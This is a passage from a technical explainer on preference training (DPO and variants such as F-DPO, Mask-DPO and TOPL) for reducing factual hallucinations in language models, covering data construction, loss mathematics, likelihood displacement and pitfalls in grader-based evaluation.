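A developer may already have preference data that raters produced for general helpfulness, but such data can reward false answers. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, give the example of a rater who compares two answers to a question about the capital of Australia and prefers a confident sentence about Sydney to the single word "Canberra". Ordinary DPO would then make the wrong answer more probable.

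To fix this, they swap the two answers when only the preferred one is false. They started with Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 pairs, and had GPT-4o-mini label each answer as factual or hallucinated. They also created more false answers by having a language model add two or three errors to correct ones. Of the final 45,000 pairs, 20,000 had a factual chosen answer and a hallucinated rejected one, 15,000 had two factual answers, and 10,000 had two hallucinated ones.

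The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini rated below 5 out of 10 for factuality. The last column adds a change to the DPO loss that requires a wider gap when only the chosen answer is factual:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with swapping | Swapping and changed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
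| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary DPO made four of these five models less factual, as well as one of the two smaller models in the study. Swapping lowered the rate for all five, but for three of them it did little more than reverse the harm from ordinary DPO. The changed loss produced most of the improvement for Qwen3-8B and much of it for Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

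GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the trained models may partly have learned to produce answers that it rates highly. It also judged the answers without a source document. A general model like this may detect that Sydney is not the capital of Australia, but it cannot reliably detect a wrong CVE number or an altered pressure limit. In a specialised field, the labels should come from a registry or the source text.

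The labelling prompt is also poorly suited to abstention. It instructed GPT-4o-mini to mark vague, incomplete or unverifiable answers as hallucinated, which could easily include "I don't know". A developer who combines repaired data with abstention pairs should give abstentions a separate label. Otherwise, the repaired data may train the model not to abstain while the abstention pairs train it to do so.

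### Who should write the answers

It might seem best to have an expert or a stronger model write the chosen answers. Three studies tested this and found that it can make a model much worse. The "before" scores for Llama-2 in the table are from after supervised fine-tuning, and each study measured factual accuracy differently, so the scores are comparable only within a study:

| Study and model | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Before | After |
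|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, Llama-2 7B | Own | Own | 37.9 | 41.6 |
| Lin, Llama-2 7B | Own, written with retrieved documents | Own | 35.7 | 23.5 |
| Gu, Llama-3.1-8B | Own | Own | 49.2 | 77.5 |
| Gu, Llama-3.1-8B | Another model's | Another model's | 49.2 | 59.4 |
| Gu, Llama-3.1-8B | Own, written with a reference document | Own | 49.2 | 39.4 |
| Zhang, Baichuan1 | Own | Own | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Zhang, Baichuan1 | Own, written with an encyclopedia text | Own | 48.2 | 18.2 |
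| Zhang, Baichuan1 | GPT-4's | Own | 48.2 | 5.4 |
| Zhang, Baichuan1 | GPT-4's | GPT-4's | 48.2 | 49.1 |

The first two rows come from *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024). In all three studies, the models improved most when they had generated both the chosen and the rejected answers. They got worse whenever the two answers came from different sources, even though the chosen answers were more accurate.

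Zhang and colleagues used the same GPT-4 answers as chosen answers in two experiments. Accuracy hardly changed when the rejected answers also came from GPT-4, but it fell to 5.4% when they came from Baichuan1 itself. The facts in the chosen answers therefore can't have caused the drop by themselves. It probably happened because the chosen and rejected answers differed in style. DPO can widen the gap in probability between them by training the model to avoid its usual way of writing, without teaching it which facts are right.

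Training on another model's answers is not always a serious disadvantage if that model writes both the chosen and the rejected answer. Qwen2-7B reached 58.2% with pairs written by Baichuan and 58.8% with its own. But its average over six tests, which also covered other abilities, rose by only 0.5 points with Baichuan's pairs, compared with 2.2 with its own. Pairs can also come from existing datasets. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-0.5B on 21,000 pairs from HaluEval, a public dataset that supplies a reference answer and a false one for each prompt.

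The GPT-4 pairs also happen to test the effect of changing one detail in a closed-book task. In the published examples, the right and wrong answers are identical except for a detail such as the year, 1954 in one and 1958 in the other. Training on these pairs raised Baichuan1's accuracy by 0.8 points and lowered Qwen2-7B's by 0.5. Liu and colleagues' similar pairs worked well when the documents were in the prompt. The studies differ in too many other ways for a strict comparison, but we would expect this contrast if such pairs mainly improve how a model reads documents in its prompt.

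DetailDPO avoids the mismatch in style because the rejected answer is a copy of the chosen one. A developer can go further and use the model's own text for both. *HII-DPO* (2026) does something similar for models that describe images. The model being trained writes both answers, which start with the same words and diverge at a sentence that is accurate in the chosen answer but mentions an object missing from the image in the rejected one. For the storage tanks, the developer could take an answer in which the model correctly gave 70 MPa and make the rejected answer by changing the number to 75, which the model gave in another attempt.

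### Correct answers the model does not know

Suppose the officer asks about the pressure limit without supplying the standard, and the model never learned the number. Training on a pair with "70 MPa" as the chosen answer and "75 MPa" as the rejected one carries the same risk as fine-tuning on unknown facts, because the model may learn to state a precise limit whenever someone asks for one.

Lin and colleagues found that training a model on more accurate answers can make it fabricate more. In biographies written by Llama-2, 55% of the claims were correct when the model had retrieved documents, compared with 39% when it did not. The researchers used the biographies written with documents as chosen answers, but trained and tested the model without the documents. Wrong claims per biography rose from 23.7 to 34.9, and correct ones fell slightly, from 13.5 to 12.7. Lin and colleagues conclude that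 the training pushed the model to state things it did not know.

The mismatch in style probably contributed too, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the unknown facts did on their own. Gekhman and colleagues' fine-tuning results do make some harm plausible.

If a document supplied the chosen value, the developer should include that document in the training prompt, as Liu and colleagues did, so that the model can learn to find the value instead of reciting it from memory. For closed-book questions, the developer can sample the model repeatedly and use the correct value as a chosen answer only if it appears in some of the samples. If it never appears, it is safer to use "I don't know" as the chosen answer or leave the question out.

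### How many pairs

More pairs help, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Zhang and colleagues raised Baichuan1's accuracy by 9.1 points with about 97,000 pairs and by 10.1 points with about 743,000. Chaduvula and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on a quarter, half and all of their 45,000 pairs. The share of its answers that scored below 5 for factuality was 5.0% with a quarter of the pairs and 1.2% with either half or all of them.

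The variety of topics seems to matter more than the number of questions. Gu and colleagues trained one model on three questions about each of 894 topics and another on one question about each of 2,682 topics. Both had the same number of questions, but the first scored 65.0% and the second 69.0%. With twice as many questions, the model trained on more topics again did better, by 73.0% to 71.6%.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result on a much smaller scale. The task was writing sonnets, which has no factual answers. Training on 97 pairs improved the score slightly, while training on 325 pairs made from only 65 prompts did not. The differences were tiny, so this is weak evidence.

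Making pairs by changing one detail makes it easy to build a large dataset with little variety. Each of Liu and colleagues' cases could give five pairs, so their 10,000 training pairs may come from as few as 2,000 cases. A security team that can make only 2,000 pairs would probably do better to take one from each of 2,000 advisories than five from each of 400.

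## What the training does to a wrong number

DPO updates the model's parameters using a loss that compares the probabilities of the two answers in each pair. This loss can fall without the right number becoming any more likely.

### From preferences to a loss

The derivation starts with a model of how people choose. Suppose that every answer to a prompt has a hidden score, and that better answers have higher ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, a judge prefers the chosen answer to the rejected one with probability

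P = σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

Here σ is the S-shaped curve that Smith and colleagues used for reference quality. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate model to estimate the scores and then adjusts the language model to earn high ones. To stop the language model from drifting too far, it subtracts a charge for departing from the reference model. It maximises

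average score − β × average of ln(π/π_ref)

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the frozen reference model assigns to the same answer. The number β (beta) sets the size of the penalty.

Mathematically, the best model for this objective has a simple form. It takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score:

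π = π_ref × e^(score/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to 1. Solving for the score gives β ln(π/π_ref) + β ln Z. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt and therefore the same Z, which disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. *ACPO* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, follows the same route to the DPO loss:

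loss = −ln σ(β × margin)

margin = (ln π − ln π_ref for the chosen answer) − (ln π − ln π_ref for the rejected answer)

Each bracket measures how much the probability of one answer has changed since training began. The scores no longer appear in the formula, so the developer doesn't need a model to estimate them.

### A lower loss with a less likely right answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is usually tiny and easier to handle as a logarithm. A log-probability of −10 means a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Each further drop of 1 makes the answer about 2.7 times less likely.

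Suppose that the reference model gives both answers a log-probability of −10, and that β is 0.1. Three possible states of the model are:

| State | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both answers fall | −12 | −20 | 8 | 0.371 |
| Only the chosen answer rises | −2 | −10 | 8 | 0.371 |

At the start, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. In the second row, the chosen answer has moved by −2 and the rejected one by −10, so the margin is −2 − (−10) = 8. The loss falls to 0.371, although the correct answer is now about seven times less likely than at the start. In the third row, the correct answer is about 3,000 times more likely than at the start, and the loss is again 0.371.

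Because the margin is measured in logarithms, it is also easier to widen by lowering the rejected answer's probability than by raising the chosen answer's. Raising the chosen answer from 50% to 100% would add only 0.69 to the margin, while cutting the rejected answer from 1% to 0.01% adds 4.6. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows the same effect in a plot of the loss, which is lowest when the rejected answer's probability is close to zero, whatever the probability of the chosen one.

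Ruling out a wrong answer helps less with identifiers than with most other details. If the only options are "shall" and "should", ruling out "should" leaves the right word. But suppose a model gives equal probability to all 100,000 five-digit endings of a CVE number. Removing one wrong ending would raise the right one's probability only from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 99,999. DPO can teach the right number for the flaw that a training pair corrects, because the chosen answer contains that number, if it raises the chosen answer's probability enough. The pair doesn't contain the right number for any other flaw.

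### Experiments in which the chosen answer lost probability

The loss allows the chosen answer's probability to fall but doesn't by itself cause this, because DPO directly pushes that probability up. In practice, the fall is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers towards zero.

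Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, and they reproduced it in about the simplest setting possible. They trained each model on one prompt, a statement that it had to agree or disagree with in a single token. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

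| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen | Opposite or different answers that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None listed |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the chosen and rejected words had opposite meanings, most of the lost probability went to harmless variants, such as "yes" without a capital. When they had similar meanings, training could make the opposite answer more likely. An identifier such as CVE-2021-44228 has few harmless variants, because a model can change the sentence around it but not any of its digits without making it wrong.

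The explanation lies in how a model chooses a token. It summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, a vector, and compares it with a vector for each possible next token. The better the match, the higher the token's score. DPO moves the summary in the direction given by the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. In a made-up example with two numbers per word, the first shows how affirmative a word is and the second how common:

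| Word | Vector | Change in score when the summary moves by (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| Never (rejected) | (−2, 0) | −2 |
| Yes | (1, 1) | +2 |

"No" minus "Never" is (1, 1). The negative meaning the two words share largely cancels out, and the remainder happens to point towards "Yes". DPO also adjusts the word vectors themselves, which helps "No", but in the experiments this effect was too small to offset the push towards "Yes".

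Razin and colleagues did not test numbers, but something similar might happen with them. If a model represents pressures partly by their size, training it to prefer 70 MPa over 80 MPa could also raise the probability of 60 MPa.

For longer answers, they derived a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It adds up the model's summaries at every position of the chosen answer, does the same for the rejected one, and compares the two totals:

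CHES = (chosen total · rejected total) − (chosen total · chosen total)

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. A higher score means more similar answers. Razin and colleagues ranked public preference data by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the loss.

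The formula suggests some risk that training lowers the probability of the chosen answer when the two answers in a pair differ in one detail. The totals for two such answers are nearly identical, so the pair's score is close to zero, while two very different answers of equal length would usually have a negative score. Liu and colleagues measured errors, not this probability, so their results on such pairs don't show whether it fell. But the errors fell by 61%, so most of any lost probability can't have gone to wrong details.

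A more concrete risk is that training a model to prefer a well-worded "I don't know" over a clumsy one could make it abstain less. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. The models already refused most of these requests, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. After training, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Pairing each abstention with an invented value is safer.

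### Where the lost probability goes

If the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely, other answers must become more likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, looked for these in models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 preference pairs and regularly measured the probability of several kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts, including rephrased versions of both answers in the pair.

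During DPO, every kind of prepared answer became less likely. The probability moved to the sequence made up of the model's most probable token at each position, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. The log-probability of the chosen answers had risen more slowly during supervised fine-tuning, from −130 to −90.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a short formula for it. When training pushes one wrong token down, the score of every other token rises in proportion to that token's current probability. A token that is already likely therefore gains most. In the following made-up example, training pushes down one wrong code in a single large step and does nothing to support the right one. For simplicity, each code is one token:

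| Candidate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong code | 40% | 2.7% |
| Another wrong code | 30% | 74.1% |
| Right code | 5% | 4.5% |
| Thousands of other codes together | 25% | 18.6% |

The model now almost never gives the rejected code, but it gives a different wrong one about three-quarters of the time. A test that checked only for the rejected code would count those wrong answers as successes.

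The effect is worse when the rejected answer was already unlikely. Ren and Sutherland see this as one reason DPO works better on answers the model generated itself, since these are usually among its more likely answers.

A real DPO pair also pushes the chosen answer up, which can cancel the squeezing. At the first token where the two answers differ, the preceding text is the same in both. In Ren and Sutherland's formula, the two pushes then combine to raise the chosen token's score and lower the rejected token's, with no direct effect on the scores of other tokens. This doesn't conflict with the single-token results of Razin and colleagues, who describe an indirect effect through the summary vector that all tokens share.

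Suppose the chosen answer is CVE-2021-44228, the rejected one is CVE-2021-49117, and the model writes one digit at a time. After "CVE-2021-4", DPO raises the probability of 4 and lowers that of 9. The two texts differ from then on, so DPO no longer raises one digit and lowers another in the same prediction. After "CVE-2021-49", it lowers the probability of the next digit, 1, and the freed probability goes mainly to whichever other digit the model already favours there. If the model still sometimes writes the 9, it will tend to complete the number with different wrong digits.

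*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes another effect, this one between pairs. A single training step on one pair raised the probability of the chosen answer and lowered that of the rejected one, but it also raised the probability of answers with a similar meaning. In a dataset with many related pairs, this spillover can work against some of the chosen answers. Security data could be prone to this because the answers are so similar.

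Spillover also occurs in supervised fine-tuning. Ren and Sutherland found that fine-tuning steadily raised the probability that a model would answer one training question with the answer to another. This would fit the recurring figures in Li and Liu's financial summaries, where "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in texts about unrelated companies.

### Keeping the chosen answer from falling

The most common safeguard is to add a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, so that the loss rises whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the probability of chosen answers hardly fell with such a term, but the study had no comparison run without the term to show how much it helped. Performance on some tasks outside the training target still got worse. DPO-Positive, a related method, adds a penalty only when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it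 was under the reference model.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) instead adjusts how strongly training pushes down the rejected answer, based on the current probabilities in each pair. This targets the case Ren and Sutherland identify as the most damaging, in which training keeps pushing down an answer that is already very unlikely.

Razin and colleagues preferred to filter the data. In their refusal experiment, adding a supervised term prevented the drop in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

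Such filtering may not suit other tasks. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) applied it to UltraFeedback, a large collection of general chat preferences. Ordinary DPO scored 9.37 and 16.77 on two measures of answer quality. The scores fell to 8.13 and 13.91 with 90% of the pairs selected, and to 6.16 and 11.93 with 50%. Pairs that cause displacement can evidently still contain useful information. Neither study measured whether models get exact details right, so a developer would have to compare filtering with a supervised term on their own data.

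Ren and Sutherland's remedy is less attractive for correcting facts. They first fine-tuned the model on both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the ordinary pipeline 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. But if the rejected answers contain invented codes, the first stage trains the model to produce them, and DPO then has to undo that training.

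A supervised term has a similar limit. It makes the model more likely to produce whatever the chosen answer contains, so if the model never stored the number, the term further trains it to state facts it doesn't know. The term is better suited to source-grounded pairs and to numbers the model already recalls some of the time.

The simplest precaution is to log the average log-probability of the chosen answers alongside the loss during training. If both fall, the developer should sample new answers from the model to see which ones have become more likely.

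### Concentrating the signal on one detail

Another weakness of ordinary pairs is that the two answers usually differ in wording, order and length as well as in the number, so DPO adjusts those too. Liu and colleagues use pairs that differ in only one detail, and their paper offers a mathematical argument for why this helps.

The gradient is the direction and size of the parameter change that a pair calls for. Up to a common factor, it is a sum with one term per token position. Each term is the change that would make the chosen answer's token more likely, minus the change that would do the same for the rejected answer's token. Liu and colleagues make three assumptions:

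| Assumption | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| The answers are identical before the first changed token | True by construction, so these positions contribute exactly zero |
| At later positions where the tokens match, the term has at most size ε | Plausible if the rest of the answer hardly depends on the changed detail |
| At changed positions, the term has at least size δ | Plausible, because the tokens differ |

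The second assumption is doubtful when the rest of the answer depends on the number. In the storage-tank example, the correct answer gives the limit as 70 MPa and states that tanks at 75 MPa break the rule. The altered answer changes the limit to 80 MPa but keeps the same conclusion. That conclusion is much less probable after the altered limit, so the two terms may differ considerably. The model could also learn to reject the altered answer because it contradicts itself, rather than because its limit differs from the standard.

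From these assumptions, the paper concludes that the changed tokens dominate the gradient if

(number of unchanged tokens) × ε < √(number of changed tokens) × δ

The right-hand side is not a lower bound in general, because two changes of equal size in opposite directions add up to zero, however large they are. The bound holds if only one token changes, but if several change, it needs a further assumption about the directions of the changes.

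To test the idea, Liu and colleagues measured the gradient at each token for 500 training examples. The gradient was on average 3.82 times as large at the changed details as elsewhere. For ordinary pairs with randomly generated rejected answers, the ratio was 1.12. This supports the claim that a changed detail gets a stronger signal than any other single token.

A signal 3.82 times as strong on each changed token does not show that the details dominate the total. According to the paper, details make up about 1–5% of the tokens in a typical document. If the same share applies to the answers, there are 19 to 99 other tokens for each changed one. The stronger signal is then far from enough for the details to dominate, even under the more favourable assumption that all the changes point the same way. When the sizes of the signals are added up, the details account for between 4% and 17% of the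 total.

These percentages may be too low. According to the paper's description, the test measured each token's gradient separately rather than the difference between the two answers. It would therefore include tokens before the changed detail, whose contributions cancel in that difference. A direct test would measure the difference and report the share that comes from the changed positions.

The choice of rejected value also matters. Suppose the model gives the correct value, 70 MPa, with a probability of 30%, 75 with 60% and 80 with 1%, and one training step raises the chosen value's score by 1 and lowers the rejected value's score by 1. If 80 is the rejected value, the probability of 70 rises to 54%, but the model still gives 75 about 40% of the time. If 75 is the rejected value, the probability of 70 rises to 72% and that of 75 drops to 19%. This calculation is simplified, but it supports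 using the model's actual mistakes as rejected values where possible.

Liu and colleagues add a term for accurate quotations. It works like a supervised term for part of the chosen answer, so it may help keep correct values from losing probability.

### Ignoring the true sentences in a bad answer

Mask-DPO is for longer answers that mix true and false statements. Gu and colleagues start from the fact that an answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences. The DPO margin is therefore a sum over sentences too, and they simply leave some of them out:

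loss = −ln σ(β × [sum over true sentences in the chosen answer − sum over false sentences in the rejected answer])

Each sum adds up ln π − ln π_ref for the sentences concerned. Suppose that both answers about the storage tanks have two sentences, and that training has changed their log-probabilities as follows:

| Sentence | Change | Counted by Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen: limit is 70 MPa (true) | +1 | Yes |
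| Chosen: who needs a certificate (false) | +3 | No |
| Rejected: limit is 75 MPa (false) | −2 | Yes |
| Rejected: who needs a certificate (true) | −4 | No |

With β at 0.1, ordinary DPO gives a margin of 4 − (−6) = 10 and a loss of 0.31. But 7 of the 10 points come from making a false sentence more likely and a true one less likely. Mask-DPO leaves those two sentences out, which gives a margin of 1 − (−2) = 3 and a loss of 0.55, so training still pushes the model to improve the pressure limit.

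Displacement can still happen with the mask. The true sentences in the chosen answer can lose probability as long as the false ones in the rejected answer lose more. The mask also applies to whole sentences, so a sentence with the right product, date and severity but the wrong CVE number is treated as entirely false.

*BALTO* (2026) penalises only the wrong words. If a summary says that "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" and only the percentage is wrong, the method penalises the tokens for "11.4%" and not the rest of the claim. It uses reinforcement learning on newly generated answers instead of DPO, so it needs a checker that can locate errors during training.

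### Demanding a wider gap

Chaduvula and colleagues keep whole answers but change how hard DPO pushes. They label each answer h = 0 if it is factual and h = 1 if it contains a hallucination, and define

Δh = h of rejected − h of chosen

Swapping the misordered pairs removes every case in which Δh is −1. After that, Δh is 1 when only the chosen answer is factual and 0 when both answers have the same label. The loss becomes

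loss = −ln σ(β × [margin − λ × Δh])

For pairs with the same label, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. For pairs with different labels, the margin has to exceed λ before the loss falls below 0.693. Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100 for their main results. A margin of 100 means that the ratio between the two probabilities has changed by a factor of about 10⁴³.

What λ mainly does is stop the training signal from fading. In DPO the strength of the push is β × (1 − σ), where σ is the value inside the loss. With β at 0.1, the push as a share of its maximum is:

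| Margin reached | Ordinary DPO | With λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 50% |

At the start, the push is only twice as strong as in ordinary DPO. By the time the margin reaches 50, it is almost 150 times as strong, because the push in ordinary DPO has fallen nearly to zero. The model therefore keeps learning from factual differences long after it has nearly stopped learning from other differences.

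For identifiers this has a drawback, since the formula still allows the model to widen the gap by lowering the probability of the rejected answer. Squeezing should be strongest when training keeps lowering the probability of one invented code for a very long time. Pairs with two false answers are a separate problem, because the method treats them like any other pair with equal labels. That may be reasonable in general chat, where one flawed answer can still be more useful than another. With two wrong CVE numbers, it would train the model to prefer one of them, so a developer should leave such pairs out.

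### Other variants of DPO

Several better-known methods change the loss in other ways:

| Method | What it changes | Bearing on a wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | Uses single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs | Can use a logged error with no matching correct answer, but then nothing raises the right number for that question |
| SimPO | Drops the reference model, averages the log-probability over the answer's tokens and asks for a minimum gap | A long answer gains no advantage from its length |
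| IPO | Replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that aims at a fixed margin | The push stops at the target instead of continuing |
| ORPO | Drops the reference model and adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning | The supervised part keeps raising the chosen answer |

IPO's fixed target might be expected to prevent displacement, but Razin and colleagues found similar falls with IPO and DPO in their single-token experiments.

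There is little evidence that any of these methods is reliably better than DPO. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 versions of DPO on school mathematics problems, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and five training runs per version. The model solved 49.8% of the problems after training with ordinary DPO, 52.4% with IPO, 53.6% with DPO-Positive and 53.9% with ORPO. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from ordinary DPO, and it was worse. With five runs each, the study could easily have missed a real gain of a few points. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) found no consistent advantage for IPO, KTO or ORPO in writing product reviews.

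Liu and colleagues' results on regulatory details are consistent with this. Ordinary DPO had an error rate of 0.15, KTO 0.16 and SimPO 0.14. Keeping the DPO loss but switching to one-detail pairs, with the added quotation term, lowered the rate to 0.11. A developer with limited time should probably work on the pairs before trying another loss.

### Labelling every word

A more radical change is to stop comparing whole answers. According to *TokenRatio* (2026), earlier "token-level" methods such as TDPO still start from a preference between two complete answers and differ mainly in how they spread that signal over the tokens.

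In *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) supervise every token separately and use no preference loss. Their method, TOPL, takes summaries into which a language model has inserted errors, such as "October" in place of "November". It labels each token as correct or corrupted and trains the model to predict the label from the source document and the summary up to that point.

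During training, a small added component reads the model's internal state and outputs the probability that the token is correct. The developer then removes this component but keeps the changes that training made to the model's own layers, and the model writes text as usual. Learning to recognise wrong tokens seems to make the model less likely to write them, although the training never directly adjusted the probability of any word.

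To explain this, Huang and colleagues examined the changes that training made to the model, which have two parts. One acts as a detector of faithful and unfaithful content, and the other shifts the model's internal state in response. Increasing the weight of the second part made the summaries more factual, which supports their account.

On new summarisation datasets, TOPL had the best average factuality score for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, ahead of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and came close to the best method for Llama-3.1-8B. A version that labelled whole summaries instead of tokens did not bring similar gains. Training on correct tokens alone worked much worse than training on a similar-sized mix of correct and incorrect tokens.

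As a control, Huang and colleagues assigned the labels at random. Performance dropped sharply for Llama and Gemma, as it should if the labels matter. But Qwen3-8B still improved on its untrained version, so part of its gain may not come from learning which tokens are wrong.

In summarisation, the source document contains the right value, so a model can learn to detect a token that disagrees with it. The method may therefore work on invented revenue figures or altered pressure limits. When the model has to give a CVE number from memory, there is no document to compare it with, so a detector trained this way would have little basis for flagging an error. Huang and colleagues tested the method on summarisation and translation but did not test recall.

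## Checking that a lower error rate is real

In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, DPO cut the hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a chat model with half a billion parameters, from 85.5% to 37.7%. The test used 4,500 held-out prompts, so the model can't simply have memorised the answers. But the program that labelled answers as false was trained on the dataset that the preference pairs came from.

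### A grader trained on the same data

The preference pairs came from HaluEval, which covers questions, dialogues and summaries. In each pair, the chosen answer was HaluEval's reference answer, and the rejected one was a false answer that ChatGPT had written. The researchers also trained the grader, a small classifier, to tell these two kinds of answer apart.

On held-out HaluEval answers, the grader was right 91.3% of the time. Random mistakes at that rate would make a real improvement look smaller, but they would not create a false one. If the grader misjudged 9% of answers in each direction, a true fall in the model's error rate from 90% to 40% would appear as a fall from about 83% to 42%.

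The grader's systematic mistakes are the main danger. The reference answers and ChatGPT's fabricated answers probably differ in length and phrasing as well as in truth. DPO trains the model to write more like the reference answers, and the grader has learned to accept similar text. The score could therefore improve a lot even if the model's answers became no more accurate.

One of the paper's own tests supports this concern. The researchers hid the source text from the grader and measured its F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms (1 is perfect). The score fell from 0.96 to 0.73 for summaries, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 for short questions. The grader could therefore spot ChatGPT's false answers to short questions almost perfectly without the source, and the researchers suggest that those answers contain implausible names and numbers. A wrong CVE number looks as plausible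 as the right one, so the ability to spot implausible details would be of little use for checking identifiers.

The grader also failed on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims with evidence for or against each. The chance that it rated a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one was 51.5%, barely better than a coin toss. A classifier pretrained on biomedical articles and then trained on 484 SciFact examples reached 80.8%. The grader's other scores are exactly those of a grader that calls all 106 test claims false, when only 37 are false. Such a grader would give a biomedical model an error rate near 100% before and after training, however much the model improved.

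The fall from 85.5% to 37.7% shows that DPO changed how the model answers new prompts and made its answers look much more like HaluEval's reference answers, but not how many of those answers are true. The researchers call the result a co-evaluation and caution that the grader is not a gold standard. They tested the grader on HaluEval's answers but not on text written by Qwen2.5-0.5B, so even the starting rate of 85.5% is doubtful. It is too high if the grader marks true answers as false because their phrasing is unfamiliar.

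### F-DPO on seven models

Chaduvula and colleagues' method, F-DPO, swaps misordered pairs and demands a wider gap when only the chosen answer is factual. They tested it on held-out prompts from the same collection as the training data. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10, first for factuality and then for helpfulness:

| Model | Not factual, before | Not factual, after | Not helpful, before | Not helpful, after |
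|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 30.0% | 44.6% | 25.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 11.6% | 18.4% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 8.2% | 10.8% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 15.4% | 33.0% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 8.4% | 49.2% | 12.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 6.8% | 12.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

Gemma-2-2B ended slightly worse than it began, although the abstract describes the improvement as consistent across all seven models. All the rates are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests a test set of 500 prompts. If so, the two Gemma models changed by only nine and two answers, which could easily be chance, but the changes in the other five models are too large for that.

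Helpfulness improved for every model, which is some evidence that the models did not just learn to say less. However, GPT-4o-mini, which had labelled the training pairs, also judged helpfulness.

To check the grader, Chaduvula and colleagues compared its factuality scores with people's scores on a sample of answers, whose size they do not give, and found a correlation of 0.8. This shows that the two sets of scores tend to rise and fall together, but they could still disagree about which answers fall below 5. A grader that always gave two points too many would correlate perfectly with people's scores and still miss many false answers. It would also help to know how well the grader agrees with people on trained and untrained models separately, because a grader that favours the trained model's style would exaggerate the gain.

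The grading scale is too coarse for domain-critical facts. GPT-4o-mini's instructions were not to be harsh and to give mostly correct answers 8 or 9. A security advisory that is right except for one digit of the CVE number could score 8 and pass.

A model can also score well for factuality by refusing harmful requests. In one published example, a model trained with ordinary DPO complied with a request for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption and scored 1, while the F-DPO model declined and scored 9. If the test set contains many such requests, part of the reduction in error rate comes from refusals rather than from more accurate answers.

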